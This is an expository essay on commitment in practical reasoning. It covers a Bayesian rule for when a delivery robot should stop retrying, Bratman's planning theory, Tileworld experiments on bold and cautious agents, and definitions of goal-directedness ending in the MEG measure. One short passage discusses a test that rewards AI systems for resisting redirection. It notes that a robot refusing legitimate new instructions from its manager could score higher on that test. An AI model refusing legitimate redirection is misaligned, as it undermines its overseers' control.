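A failure is weak evidence that the delivery is impossible, because even a possible delivery fails seven times out of ten. Repeated failures are stronger evidence. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the delivery is possible after *n* failures is:

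0.9 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1)

The expected return on the next attempt is this chance multiplied by 0.3 and by 100. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the return is more than 5, so the chance must be above 0.167.

| Failures so far | Chance that the delivery is possible | Expected return on the next attempt | Is it worth the cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 27.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | 18.1 | Yes |
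| 10 | 0.20 | 6.1 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.15 | 4.5 | No |

The robot should therefore stop after 11 failures. It only has to consider the next attempt, because each failure further lowers the chance of success. If the next attempt isn't worth making, no later attempt will be either.

When the robot stops, there is still a 15 per cent chance that the delivery is possible. In 1,000 such errands, the robot would complete about 882 deliveries and give up on 118, of which about 18 were possible. A robot that stopped only when it was 99 per cent sure that the delivery was impossible would need 20 failures. After the eleventh failure, its extra attempts would cost about 41 units on average, for an expected return of about 15, so the 18 missed deliveries are not a sign that the first robot stops too early.

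The logical definitions of commitment cannot express this policy, because they do not represent costs or degrees of belief. Repeated failure never reduces the chance that delivery is possible to zero, so Cohen and Levesque's robot would never become certain that delivery was impossible and could never stop on those grounds. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded robot would not try even once, because at 0.9 it is not certain that delivery is possible. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) replaces beliefs about feasibility with maximum and minimum probabilities, but an agent's commitment still falls only when the agent believes that the goal is achieved or no longer feasible. The robot in the example stops because another attempt is not worth making, even though the goal may well be feasible.

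How sure the robot should be that the delivery is impossible before it stops depends partly on each attempt's chance of success. If that chance were only 0.1, another attempt would be worthwhile only while the probability that the delivery was possible stayed above 0.5. The robot would stop after 21 failures, when that probability would still be about 0.5.

The robot can also calculate its limit before it starts, since all it will learn along the way is that it has failed again. Eleven attempts at 5 units each give a budget of 55. This resembles the budget of effort that Singh proposed for each intention. The robot doesn't have to repeat the calculation after every failure unless it learns something new.

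The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the robot drives down the same blocked corridor 11 times, it learns very little about whether it could deliver the parcel by another route, so it should vary its plans before it treats repeated failures as evidence that the delivery is impossible. The calculation also assumes that an impossible delivery stays impossible. If the obstacle is a broken lift that someone may repair, the robot may do better to suspend the delivery and try again later.

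## Does commitment pay better than constant reconsideration?

At first sight, an agent that reconsiders its goals at every moment seems to do at least as well as one that commits to them, and sometimes better. Suppose the delivery robot is halfway to room 12. If the delivery is still the best thing it can do, the robot would choose it again anyway, so the commitment adds nothing. If another errand has become more valuable, the commitment keeps the robot from switching to it.

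Donald Davidson came close to accepting this. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), quotes him as comparing a present intention to "an interim report". For Davidson, an intention reflects what seems desirable given the agent's current beliefs, and the agent generally has no reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman finds the comparison misleading because it leaves out the drawbacks of choosing again.

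### Thinking takes time

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) gives two reasons for settling matters in advance. Deliberation takes time and attention, so an agent that left every decision to the last moment would often have to act before it had finished thinking. Agents also need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Given that intention, he only has to work out how to reach the airport. He can rule out the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting an old friend then, and his spouse can plan to meet him when he lands. If he kept reconsidering the flight, he would have to reconsider all these arrangements too.

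New information sometimes means an agent must reconsider a plan. If the airline cancels the flight, Bratman must reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they can't do. Other information, such as an extra reason for flying on Sunday, gives him no reason to reconsider. The difficult cases are those where the plan is still possible but the reasons for it are weaker. For example, a man who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert might find on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford one.

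Let *G* be what an agent would gain by switching to its best alternative. Let *C* be what it would lose by reconsidering, including the time it takes and the disruption to other plans.

- If *G* is zero or less, a fresh choice would confirm the old one, and the agent would have wasted *C*.
- If *G* is positive but smaller than *C*, a fresh choice would select something else, but the agent does better not to make that choice.
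- If *G* is larger than *C*, the agent should reconsider.

The puzzle assumed that choosing is free. If *C* is zero, every improvement is worth having, however small, and commitment is indeed pointless.

An agent rarely knows *G* before deliberating, so it has to use the average value of *G*. Suppose the robot needs 10 seconds to rethink its route, and one time in five it finds a route that saves 30 seconds. Rethinking then takes 10 seconds and saves only 6 on average, so the robot should keep driving, even though it will sometimes miss a shortcut.

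Working out whether to reconsider at every turn would itself take time. Bratman therefore thinks people mostly rely on habits that determine, without deliberation, whether new information makes them reconsider. A habit is reasonable if it serves the person well enough in the long run, and keeping an intention because of a reasonable habit is reasonable too. If the intention was also reasonable to begin with, so is the resulting action.

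### Caution and boldness in a repair robot

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned these ideas into a design for artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, so the agent spends no time weighing them. An override mechanism lets the agent consider a conflicting option anyway if it meets conditions that the designer has set. The agent is *cautious* when a conflicting option triggers the override and the agent reconsiders its plans, and *bold* when the option doesn't trigger it.

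Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty screen, carrying a new picture tube because it assumes the old one has burnt out.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the deliberation costs more than it gains |
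| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the plan stays the same |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Keeps to its plan | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Keeps to its plan | No, a quick comparison would have been worthwhile |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would hold up important work | Keeps to its plan | Yes |

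In the last case, Rosie passes over a better tube because it never compares the two. Bratman and colleagues say this is no criticism of the design, because the improvement was too small to justify the work of discovering it and switching tubes.

No override mechanism can avoid every mistake in the table. It would have to know the result of weighing an option before weighing it, so as to let through only those that would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues remark that an agent that knew this might as well adopt the new option immediately. A designer can only choose which mistakes the agent makes more often. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there might be an alternative to using one, even though this will waste some thought. Rosie should ignore the spare tubes if one is much like another, and will occasionally miss a better one as a result.

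### Temptation and discouragement

Limited time can't explain every case in which people are wise to keep an intention. Someone who resolves on Sunday to go running on Monday morning can reconsider in a few seconds when the alarm rings, but she may reach a bad answer. In *Bibliography*, an annotated list of his own work, Holton refers to findings that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not necessarily irrationally. The runner may come to believe that missing one run will make no difference, and she may be right.

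If she gets up and runs anyway, she seems to be acting against her own judgement. Holton argues in "Rational Resolve" (2004) that she need not be. It can be rational for her not to reconsider either what she will do or what it would be best to do. She would change her mind if she thought about it, but until she does, she still holds her earlier judgement. For Holton, weakness of will is giving up an intention too readily, even if the person thinks at the time that she is acting for the best.

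Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions. A runner, for example, intends to go running and also intends not to let temptation overturn that first intention. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the second intention is just as open to temptation. If the runner can persuade herself that one missed run doesn't matter, she can presumably persuade herself that one broken resolution doesn't matter either. This is a good objection to relying on a second intention, but it has less force against a habit of not asking whether to run, because a habit can work without her having to defend it.

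People also abandon goals they still want, even when nothing tempts them away. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that many do so because they lose confidence that further effort will succeed. The paper cites a study of a spatial reasoning test on which men usually score higher than women. When the researchers required everyone to answer every question, so nobody could give up on one for lack of confidence, the difference disappeared.

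Morton and Paul's main example is a PhD student who gets a poor grade, misses deadlines and waits too long for feedback, all of which is evidence about her chances of finishing. Suppose she values a PhD at 100 and a law degree at 60, and gives herself a 0.9 chance of finishing law school, for an expected value of 54. She should stay if her chance of finishing the PhD is 0.6, but leave as soon as it falls to 0.5. Morton and Paul point out that people who always switched at that point would rarely complete anything difficult, because most long projects go through a period when the prospects look poor.

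They think that committing to a goal should raise the amount of evidence a student requires before she revises her estimate of success. She should still be willing to reconsider, because quitting is often right and a student who ignores feedback can't improve. Accuracy comes first and rules out some ways of responding to evidence. If several remain, she may adopt one that helps her persevere.

The argument works only where reasonable people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. It doesn't apply to a robot that knows the chance of success of each attempt, as in the calculation where it should stop after 11 failures, because Bayes' rule then gives a single answer. Morton and Paul also accept that some people persevere out of delusion and ought to quit. They suggest that people in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better if they are more sensitive to bad news,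 presumably because being wrong would harm them more.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that the account does not explain how deliberation before a commitment fits with deliberation after it. Evidence that would have stopped the student from applying may not be enough to make her leave. Morton and Paul can reply that frequent changes of mind are harmful only once she has begun. But that gives her a reason to be slow to leave, and less clearly a reason to believe that she will succeed.

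### Is it just the sunk-cost fallacy?

An economist might suspect that the student stays because she has already put in three years. Steele (1996) states the usual doctrine that the cost of an action is what the agent gives up by taking it, so only costs the agent can still avoid should affect a decision. Past costs are *sunk* because nobody can avoid them now.

Suppose the robot has used 40 units of battery on the way to room 12 and needs 5 more to get there. It should compare the value of the delivery with the 5 units and ignore the 40. Past effort still matters indirectly, because it has brought the robot close to the door. Carrying on for this reason is not the sunk cost fallacy, but it would be a fallacy for the robot to be equally reluctant to stop after using 40 units to drive in the wrong direction.

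Bratman's case for commitment passes this test, because reconsidering would take time and upset arrangements, and the agent can still avoid both. Holton's runner and Morton and Paul's student don't have to count past effort either. The sunk-cost charge does apply to anyone whose only reason for continuing is how much they have already put in.

Some philosophers defend a version of even that reason. According to Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that an action's value depends partly on what happens afterwards, so a present action can redeem an earlier one. The student's first three years may have been for nothing if she leaves, but finishing her thesis would make them the start of an achievement.

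*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues more narrowly that an investment is not yet sunk while a person can still change what it contributes to her life as an agent who pursues goals over time. This is consistent with Steele's rule and adds a possible future benefit of continuing. That benefit could matter to a person who cares how her life goes as a whole, but it doesn't give a delivery robot a reason to finish an errand.

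### Following a rule that does worse

The more serious objection is that the habits Bratman relies on may lead to what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship". Smart accused some moral theorists of this, by which he meant obeying a generally useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would do more good. An agent seems open to the same accusation if it keeps an inferior plan because its habit of not reconsidering usually works well.

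Bratman's defence limits what a habit can justify. A good habit can make it reasonable not to reconsider, as long as the agent hasn't in fact reconsidered. If Rosie ignores the spare tube out of a good habit, Rosie has acted reasonably, even if the spare was better and easy to compare. But if Rosie does compare the tubes and sees that switching is worthwhile, the habit is no reason to fit the worse one. Bratman contrasts this with the philosopher Edward McClennen's suggestion, which would judge actions by the agent's general policy without this restriction.

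Bratman also conjectures that the unrestricted view may suit artificial intelligence better. People have to decide what to do from within a situation, based on what they have noticed, whereas a designer can compare two policies from outside and install the one that scores higher on average, even if it sometimes does worse. Computer scientists were already measuring such averages when he wrote this.

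### Tests in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for comparing agents. A robot on a grid pushes tiles into holes and steers around obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter controls. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for managing an agent's reasoning to depend largely on its environment.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to make a plan, and how bold it was. The boldest agent replanned only after completing its plan, an intermediate agent after every four steps, and the most cautious after every step.

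Bold agents did better when planning was slow. To see why, suppose a hole is eight steps away and making each plan takes as long as moving two steps.

| Agent | Plans made | Time spent planning | Total time to reach the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replans after the whole plan | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Replans every four steps | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Replans every step | 8 | 16 | 24 |

If the hole vanishes after three steps, however, the bold agent still walks the other five. These wasted steps become more common as the world changes faster. When planning took little time, the cautious agents in the experiment did as well as the bold ones in fast-changing worlds.

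Kinny and Georgeff also tested a bold agent that replanned if its target vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents throughout. In the example above, this agent would reach the hole in 10 time units if the hole stayed, and would spend 2 more on a new plan only if the hole disappeared. It is bold about its plan, and its commitment is close to single-minded because it gives up as soon as it learns that it can't succeed.

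This agent's advantage comes largely from the simplicity of its world. Agents in the 1991 study had perfect knowledge of the present without having to check, so they learned immediately that a hole had vanished. The delivery robot cannot see from the ground floor whether builders have bricked up room 12. It would have to spend time checking, or find out when it got there.

### When does commitment help most?

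In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld. Agents could carry several tiles at once but burned more fuel when they did, and they had to refuel at a gas station. They earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, and they could stockpile tiles. An agent therefore had more to deliberate about than which hole was nearest.

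Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, and the agent took one tick to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, and the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. The table gives some of the results. The *t* value measures the difference between the two agents' average scores relative to how much scores varied from trial to trial.

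| Rate of change | *t* | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | Not significant |
| 5 | 3.15 | p < 0.0025 |
| 10 | 5.73 | p < 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | p < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | p < 0.0005 |
| 60 | 0.71 | Not significant |

The difference was not significant in the slowest or the fastest world. In the slowest, scores varied a great deal because an agent sometimes had time to complete every task. In the fastest, both agents completed so few tasks that their scores could differ only slightly.

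The gain from commitment was largest when the world changed at a moderate rate. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. As the world changes faster, more options appear and the agent has less time to consider them, so it benefits more from ignoring some of them. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good opportunity does more harm. At first the benefit grows faster, but later the harm catches up.

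The gain was also "not enormous", as Pollack describes it. Beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no further improvement, and making an already uncommitted agent even less committed did not worsen its performance.

Pollack's results favour commitment more consistently than those of Kinny and Georgeff, whose cautious agents did well in some worlds. This may be partly because even Pollack's strongly committed agents could reconsider when an option looked important enough. Kinny and Georgeff's successful bold agent of 1991 similarly reconsidered when its target vanished, so neither experiment supports ignoring all new information until a plan is complete.

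### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

In these experiments the designer fixed the agent's boldness in advance, which is a drawback if nobody knows how fast the world will change. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes an ideal agent that deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. This ideal doesn't account for the effort of deliberating. By this standard, Rosie did well to reconsider the repairable tube, even though the effort outweighed the gain.

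Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), included the cost. Following a theory by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, they treat deliberation as one more action that the agent can take:

value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent deliberating

The agent deliberates if this is worth more than taking the next step of its plan. To apply the idea in Tileworld, they used a simple estimate. The agent keeps going if

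distance to its present target < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ expected number of new holes

Suppose the average distance is 12 squares and the target is 5 squares away. If the agent expects that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated, the right-hand side is 6 and the agent keeps going. If it expects three, the right-hand side is 4 and the agent reconsiders, because one of the new holes is probably closer.

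Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold agent and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide. The world took between 1 and 80 steps for each step the agent took. A hole lasted 240 to 960 world steps, which at the highest speed was only 3 to 12 agent steps.

When planning was free, the adaptive agent did best at every speed. The bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds, but the cautious one did better once the world advanced about 28 steps for each step the agent took. Schut and Wooldridge find the bold agent's advantage natural, since an agent should stick to its plan when little is likely to change. That explains why boldness does no harm in a slow world, but not why it helps, because free replanning in an unchanged world should produce the same plan again.

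The adaptive agent's lead over the bold agent shrank as planning took longer. When each plan took four time steps, the two were about equally effective, though the adaptive agent moved much less to achieve its score. Longer planning reduced the cautious agent's effectiveness the most.

The adaptive agent became less committed when planning took longer, which is surprising because longer planning times favoured bold agents in 1991. Schut and Wooldridge argue that more can change while the agent is planning, so it needs to replan sooner. But the estimate they used in Tileworld has no penalty for planning, although their general formula does. An agent that included this penalty might have reconsidered less often and kept more of its lead.

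The adaptive agent also knew how often holes appeared and disappeared, and these rates never changed. Few agents get such help. Schut and Wooldridge planned to have later agents learn the rates themselves.

### Comparison with an ideal chooser

The puzzle at the start of this section involved an agent that makes the best choice afresh at every moment. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), Simari and Parsons tried to build one. They described Tileworld as a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each result of each action in every state of the world. A computer can use such a model to work out an optimal *policy*, which lists the best action for every state. An agent with a complete policy doesn't need commitment, because it can look up the best action at each step with almost no computation.

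The difficulty is the number of states. On an *n* × *n* grid, the agent can be on any of *n*² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, which gives *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states.

| Grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 7 × 7 | about 10¹⁶ |
| 20 × 20 | about 10¹²³ |

Simari and Parsons could compute the full policy only for grids about four or five squares across. For larger grids they used approximations, such as a policy based on only the three nearest holes. On the 7 × 7 grid, the best of these beat a BDI agent, even when replanning took the BDI agent no time. On the 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better when the world changed slowly and never did worse, even though its planning took time.

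This fits Bratman's view that commitment is useful to agents with limited resources. An agent that can make a near-best choice at every step gains nothing by holding to an earlier one. But commitment only partly explains the result on the large grid. One of the two approximate agents could see just three squares in each direction, while the BDI agent could see the whole grid, so that approximate agent may have lost because of its limited view. Simari and Parsons call their work preliminary and their approximations "somewhat crude".

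### Plans more than ends

Tileworld experiments provide more evidence about commitment to plans than about commitment to ends. The agent's end is to score points, and nothing in the grid gives it a reason to abandon that end. Individual holes are goals in a sense, but they are also interchangeable ways of scoring, so an agent that leaves one hole for a nearer one resembles the robot that changes corridors. Pollack's version has several kinds of task, but they all contribute to the same score.

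In the simplified versions that followed the 1991 design, each plan was correct and led to a single hole. An agent could fail because its target vanished but not because its own actions went wrong, so the results do not show how long to persist after repeated failures. The grid had only one agent, so no other agent relied on its plans. The experiments therefore test Bratman's argument from limited time but not his argument from coordination. Grid agents do not get tempted or discouraged, so the experiments do not test Holton's or Morton and Paul's arguments either.

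A simulation by Parsons and colleagues is closer to an ordinary errand, although it was a single run meant to show the design was feasible. A robot called Milou has to collect a potato crisp from each of two rooms, A and B, and take both to a laboratory. It heads for A because A is nearer, but the main door is closed. Another door leads to A through a corridor cluttered with boxes.

Milou's navigation system rates each plan from 0 to 1 for how adequate it is for the robot's current goal. The rating drops to 0 at the closed door to A, then rises to 0.2 when the system finds the route through the corridor. Because the rating is low, a separate program that chooses the robot's next destination sends Milou to B first. When Milou comes back, the door to A is still closed and the rating falls again. This time Milou has no other room to visit, so the program keeps the goal and Milou takes the difficult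 route.

The robot thus reorders its subgoals while keeping its larger task, and it reconsiders only when its plan has become much worse. It would be less good at detecting improvements, because the program that chooses its goals receives ratings of the current plan but no information about new opportunities. If a door opened and created a shortcut, the program would have no information about it.

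## Is persistence enough to make a system goal-directed?

Milou and the agents in Tileworld have goals because their designers programmed them in. Nobody programmed a goal into a cat, and the engineers who train a neural network may not know what it has learned to aim at. But if an observer sees such a system keep reaching the same end from different starting points and despite obstacles, that looks like good evidence that the end is its goal. Some twentieth-century philosophers and scientists went further and held that to have a goal is just to behave this way.

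### Purpose as a pattern of behaviour

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, pioneers of cybernetics, linked purpose to negative feedback. A system with negative feedback keeps correcting its behaviour in response to what it senses, as a thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm. The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel then described the behaviour of such systems more generally. Braithwaite's main idea was *plasticity*, and Nagel combined it with *persistence*. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines them roughly as follows:

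- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes.
- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, when something disturbs it within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course.

The delivery robot is plastic because it can reach room 12 from anywhere in the building, and persistent because it finds a way round the crates. Persistence in Nagel's sense requires only that a system keep heading towards its goal, whereas a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense also depends on what the agent chooses and on what it believes when it stops pursuing the goal.

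Neither of Tugby's definitions mentions purpose, so they may be able to explain purpose in terms of ordinary causes and effects. They also cover systems as different as a falcon and a heat-seeking missile, both of which change direction when their target does. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. He rejected the view that goals require intentions, because a tadpole turns into a frog without intending anything.

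On this account, a machine's goal can differ from the one its designer intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could home in on innocent people even though its builder didn't want it to.

### A marble in a bowl

The usual counterexample is a marble released at the edge of a bowl. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the edge, and it rolls back if nudged aside. It seems both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

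Nagel tried to exclude the marble with a condition called "orthogonality", which was meant to rule out processes that simply follow from physical law. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, instead argues that the marble isn't really persistent. It gets stuck if someone puts maze-like barriers in the bowl, whereas a hungry rat in a maze looks for another passage.

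Kodaj is right that the rat and the marble differ, but only in degree. The marble recovers from a nudge, but a barrier stops it. A thermostat works on a cold night but not with a candle under its sensor, and even a rat can't reach food in a sealed box. An observer can measure the range of disturbances a system overcomes, but the definition does not specify how wide that range must be before the system has a goal.

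### A cat at an empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. The cat has not reached any end, so an observer who identifies goals by the ends that systems reach cannot tell what the cat's goal is. Its crouching would be just as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse.

The observer also cannot treat every end state that a system reliably reaches as its goal. Otherwise the main goal of every living thing would be to die, as Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*.

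The obvious repair is to consider what the cat *would* do if a mouse appeared. Perhaps the cat is waiting for a mouse if it would pursue and catch one. Four cases challenge this idea. Tugby devised the first and takes the other three from earlier philosophers.

| Case | Actual goal | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| The cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared | To catch a mouse | The cat would go for the salmon |
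| Somebody is about to unlock a door, but the lock looks intimidating | To unlock the door | They would give up |
| A bird of prey always misjudges its strike | To kill its prey | It would only wound the prey |
| Somebody might put down a bowl of cream near the cat | To catch a mouse | The cat would go for the cream |

In the first three cases, the agent has a goal that it would not achieve. In the last, the cat meets the test for having the goal of getting cream, but that is not why it is crouching there.

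A defender could add "provided that nothing gets in the way", but nobody can list everything that might get in the way. If the phrase covers anything that prevents the outcome, the test becomes empty, because it then amounts to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. Tugby takes these difficulties as a reason to explore the view that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, distinct from the behaviour that reveals it.

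The cream is less of a problem if the observer also asks what would make the cat leave. If the cat is waiting for a mouse, it should leave when it sees somebody cement over the hole, but not when somebody removes all the cream from the house. The observer can therefore tell two goals apart by what makes an animal stop, even if it would chase the same things under either goal. However, this requires assuming something about what the cat believes, which Braithwaite and Nagel wanted to avoid.

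### A goal inside the system

Another answer is that the cat is after a mouse because something in its brain represents catching a mouse and helps to cause the crouching. Okasha considers this the most promising way to defend the view that goals are objective. In Okasha's view, no purely behavioural definition meets all three requirements of excluding the marble, identifying a single goal and allowing for goals that a system never reaches. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even after the stream has dried up. If the salmon has an inner state that represents the stream, that state can still guide it.

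Okasha also doubts that behaviour like the falcon's is *necessary* for having a goal. People often pursue something briefly and then give up or turn to something else. Their actions still count as goal-directed, apparently because they are acting on an idea of what they want.

It is difficult to say which systems have such inner states. Tugby finds it hard to see how very simple goal-directed systems could literally represent anything. Okasha points out that a representation need not be conscious, but accepts that it is controversial to say that a tadpole's genes represent a frog. Behaviour is also a poor guide to which systems have these states. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, as if they had planned the route. Experiments show that they follow a simple rule, using the horizontal lines in view to decide which way to move at each moment.

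Okasha suggests that if the systems people call goal-directed have no inner feature in common, people may be projecting goals onto processes that merely remind them of deliberate action.

Agent programs are easier to classify because an engineer can read them. In the goal construct of Winikoff and colleagues, the success condition determines when the agent stops, whereas an AgentSpeak program uses the words "be at room 12" only as a label for finding a plan. To be goal-directed, a system must therefore contain a description of its goal and use it to control what it does, including when it stops.

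### Starting, adjusting and stopping

Barandiaran and Rama make stopping part of their definition. For them, behaviour is goal-directed only if the goal shapes it from beginning to end:

1. *Initiation*: the behaviour starts, perhaps gradually, in relation to the goal. Somebody who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking towards that goal, but bending down to pick it up is goal-directed.
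2. *Modulation*: the agent compensates for disturbances and can switch to another method if something blocks its way.
3. *Termination*: the agent responds appropriately to success or failure.

Modulation covers what Nagel called persistence and Braithwaite called plasticity. Barandiaran and Rama use "persistence" only for trying again after a failure, which they argue can be a sign of having a goal or of lacking one.

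| Response to failure | Example | Is it goal-directed? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action because the task calls for it | Knocking on a door several times | Yes |
| Adjusting the action | Aiming the next dart more carefully | Yes |
| Trying another method | Going to a café because the shop has no ginger ale | Yes |
| Abandoning a goal for another that serves the same purpose | Giving up on finding a drink in the house and going out for one | Yes |
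| Repeating an action whatever the result | A faulty washing machine running the same program again and again | No |

If an agent carries on after achieving its supposed goal, that is also a reason to doubt that it was pursuing that goal. A robot that kept driving to room 12 after delivering its parcel would still be good at getting round crates, so we could not detect the problem by testing for persistence in Nagel's sense.

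These responses only have to be possible, so an action that succeeds at the first attempt can still be goal-directed. The goal does not have to be achievable either. Barandiaran and Rama describe a migrating bird flying towards a breeding ground that climate change has made unusable.

Barandiaran and Rama apply the account to an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in infants aged about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A again. In their view, the infant is still looking for the toy, and the mistake is a mismatch between that goal and a well-practised way of searching. An observer who looked only at the movement might instead conclude that the infant's goal was to reach for A.

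Cohen and Levesque's definition already includes a form of termination, since it sets conditions for dropping a goal. Barandiaran and Rama's requirement also covers what the agent does next. Sardina and Padgham's thirsty shopper meets it when she gives up on soda and buys water.

Barandiaran and Rama would probably not accept a robot version of the shopper, however. They trace all goals back to an organism's need to maintain itself and its way of life, so giving up a goal has aftereffects such as frustration or relief. A machine may halt just because its instructions have run out, and failure typically has no consequences for it. This argument is about whether the goals belong to the machine, and their requirement about termination is useful without it. An engineer who wants to predict whether a delivery robot will stop needs to know how it responds to failure, but not whether failure matters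 to it.

### Behaviour and mechanism in AI research

AI researchers have studied the question because many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume the systems will have goals. Their definitions split in much the same way as the philosophers' do.

Behavioural definitions often start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it does, so even a thermostat can qualify. Internal definitions depend on the kind of process the system runs. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, for example, focus on systems that search through options for the one that scores best on an internally represented objective, which a thermostat does not do. Richard Ngo's criteria include making plans and choosing between them by their expected outcomes.

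Both camps expect a goal-directed system to adapt when its circumstances change, which is close to Nagel's idea of persistence. Neither requires the system to have much success, since a bad chess player is still trying to win.

A behavioural definition of goal-directedness can easily end up covering every system. Rohin Shah has pointed out that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, meaning a rule that assigns a number to each way things could turn out. For example, the rule could assign 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. A robot that twitches at random would then be perfectly pursuing the goal of twitching in just that way. Laurent Orseau and colleagues avoid this by asking whether a simple "device", which reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, explains a system's path better than an "agent" with a goal. In their simulations, this test classed running in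 circles as device-like and heading straight for a particular place as agent-like.

Some recent tests make the stability of a goal part of the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades an AI system's "purpose". A system is at level 0 if it has no goal, level 1 if it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and level 2 if it keeps its goal within a single context. The test also covers whether the system resists hostile attempts to redirect it. A grader would need to distinguish hostile attempts from legitimate instructions. Otherwise a robot that accepts a new destination from its manager would seem to have less purpose than one that refuses.

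### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a quantitative measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

A good prediction must allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore imagine a range of model agents, one for each level of success that is possible. Each model agent is as random as it can be while achieving its level of success. The score uses whichever model agent predicts the real system best:

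MEG = max over π′ of E [ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is what it does, *n* is the number of options it has, and π′(*d* | *s*) is the probability that a model agent would do the same. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

For a single decision, the model agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × *u*), where *u* is the option's expected utility. β represents how reliably the agent chooses the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best option.

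Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. It can smell which side the cheese is on, and it goes the right way 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The calculation is as follows:

1. The best model agent also goes the right way 80 per cent of the time. This requires β = log 2, because exp(log 2) = 2, exp(−log 2) = 0.5, and 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.
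2. The average log probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
3. A random model gives log 0.5 = −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

The same calculation gives a score for any mouse in this position.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
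| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a negative score instead. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score. The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions and options, since a longer task provides more evidence.

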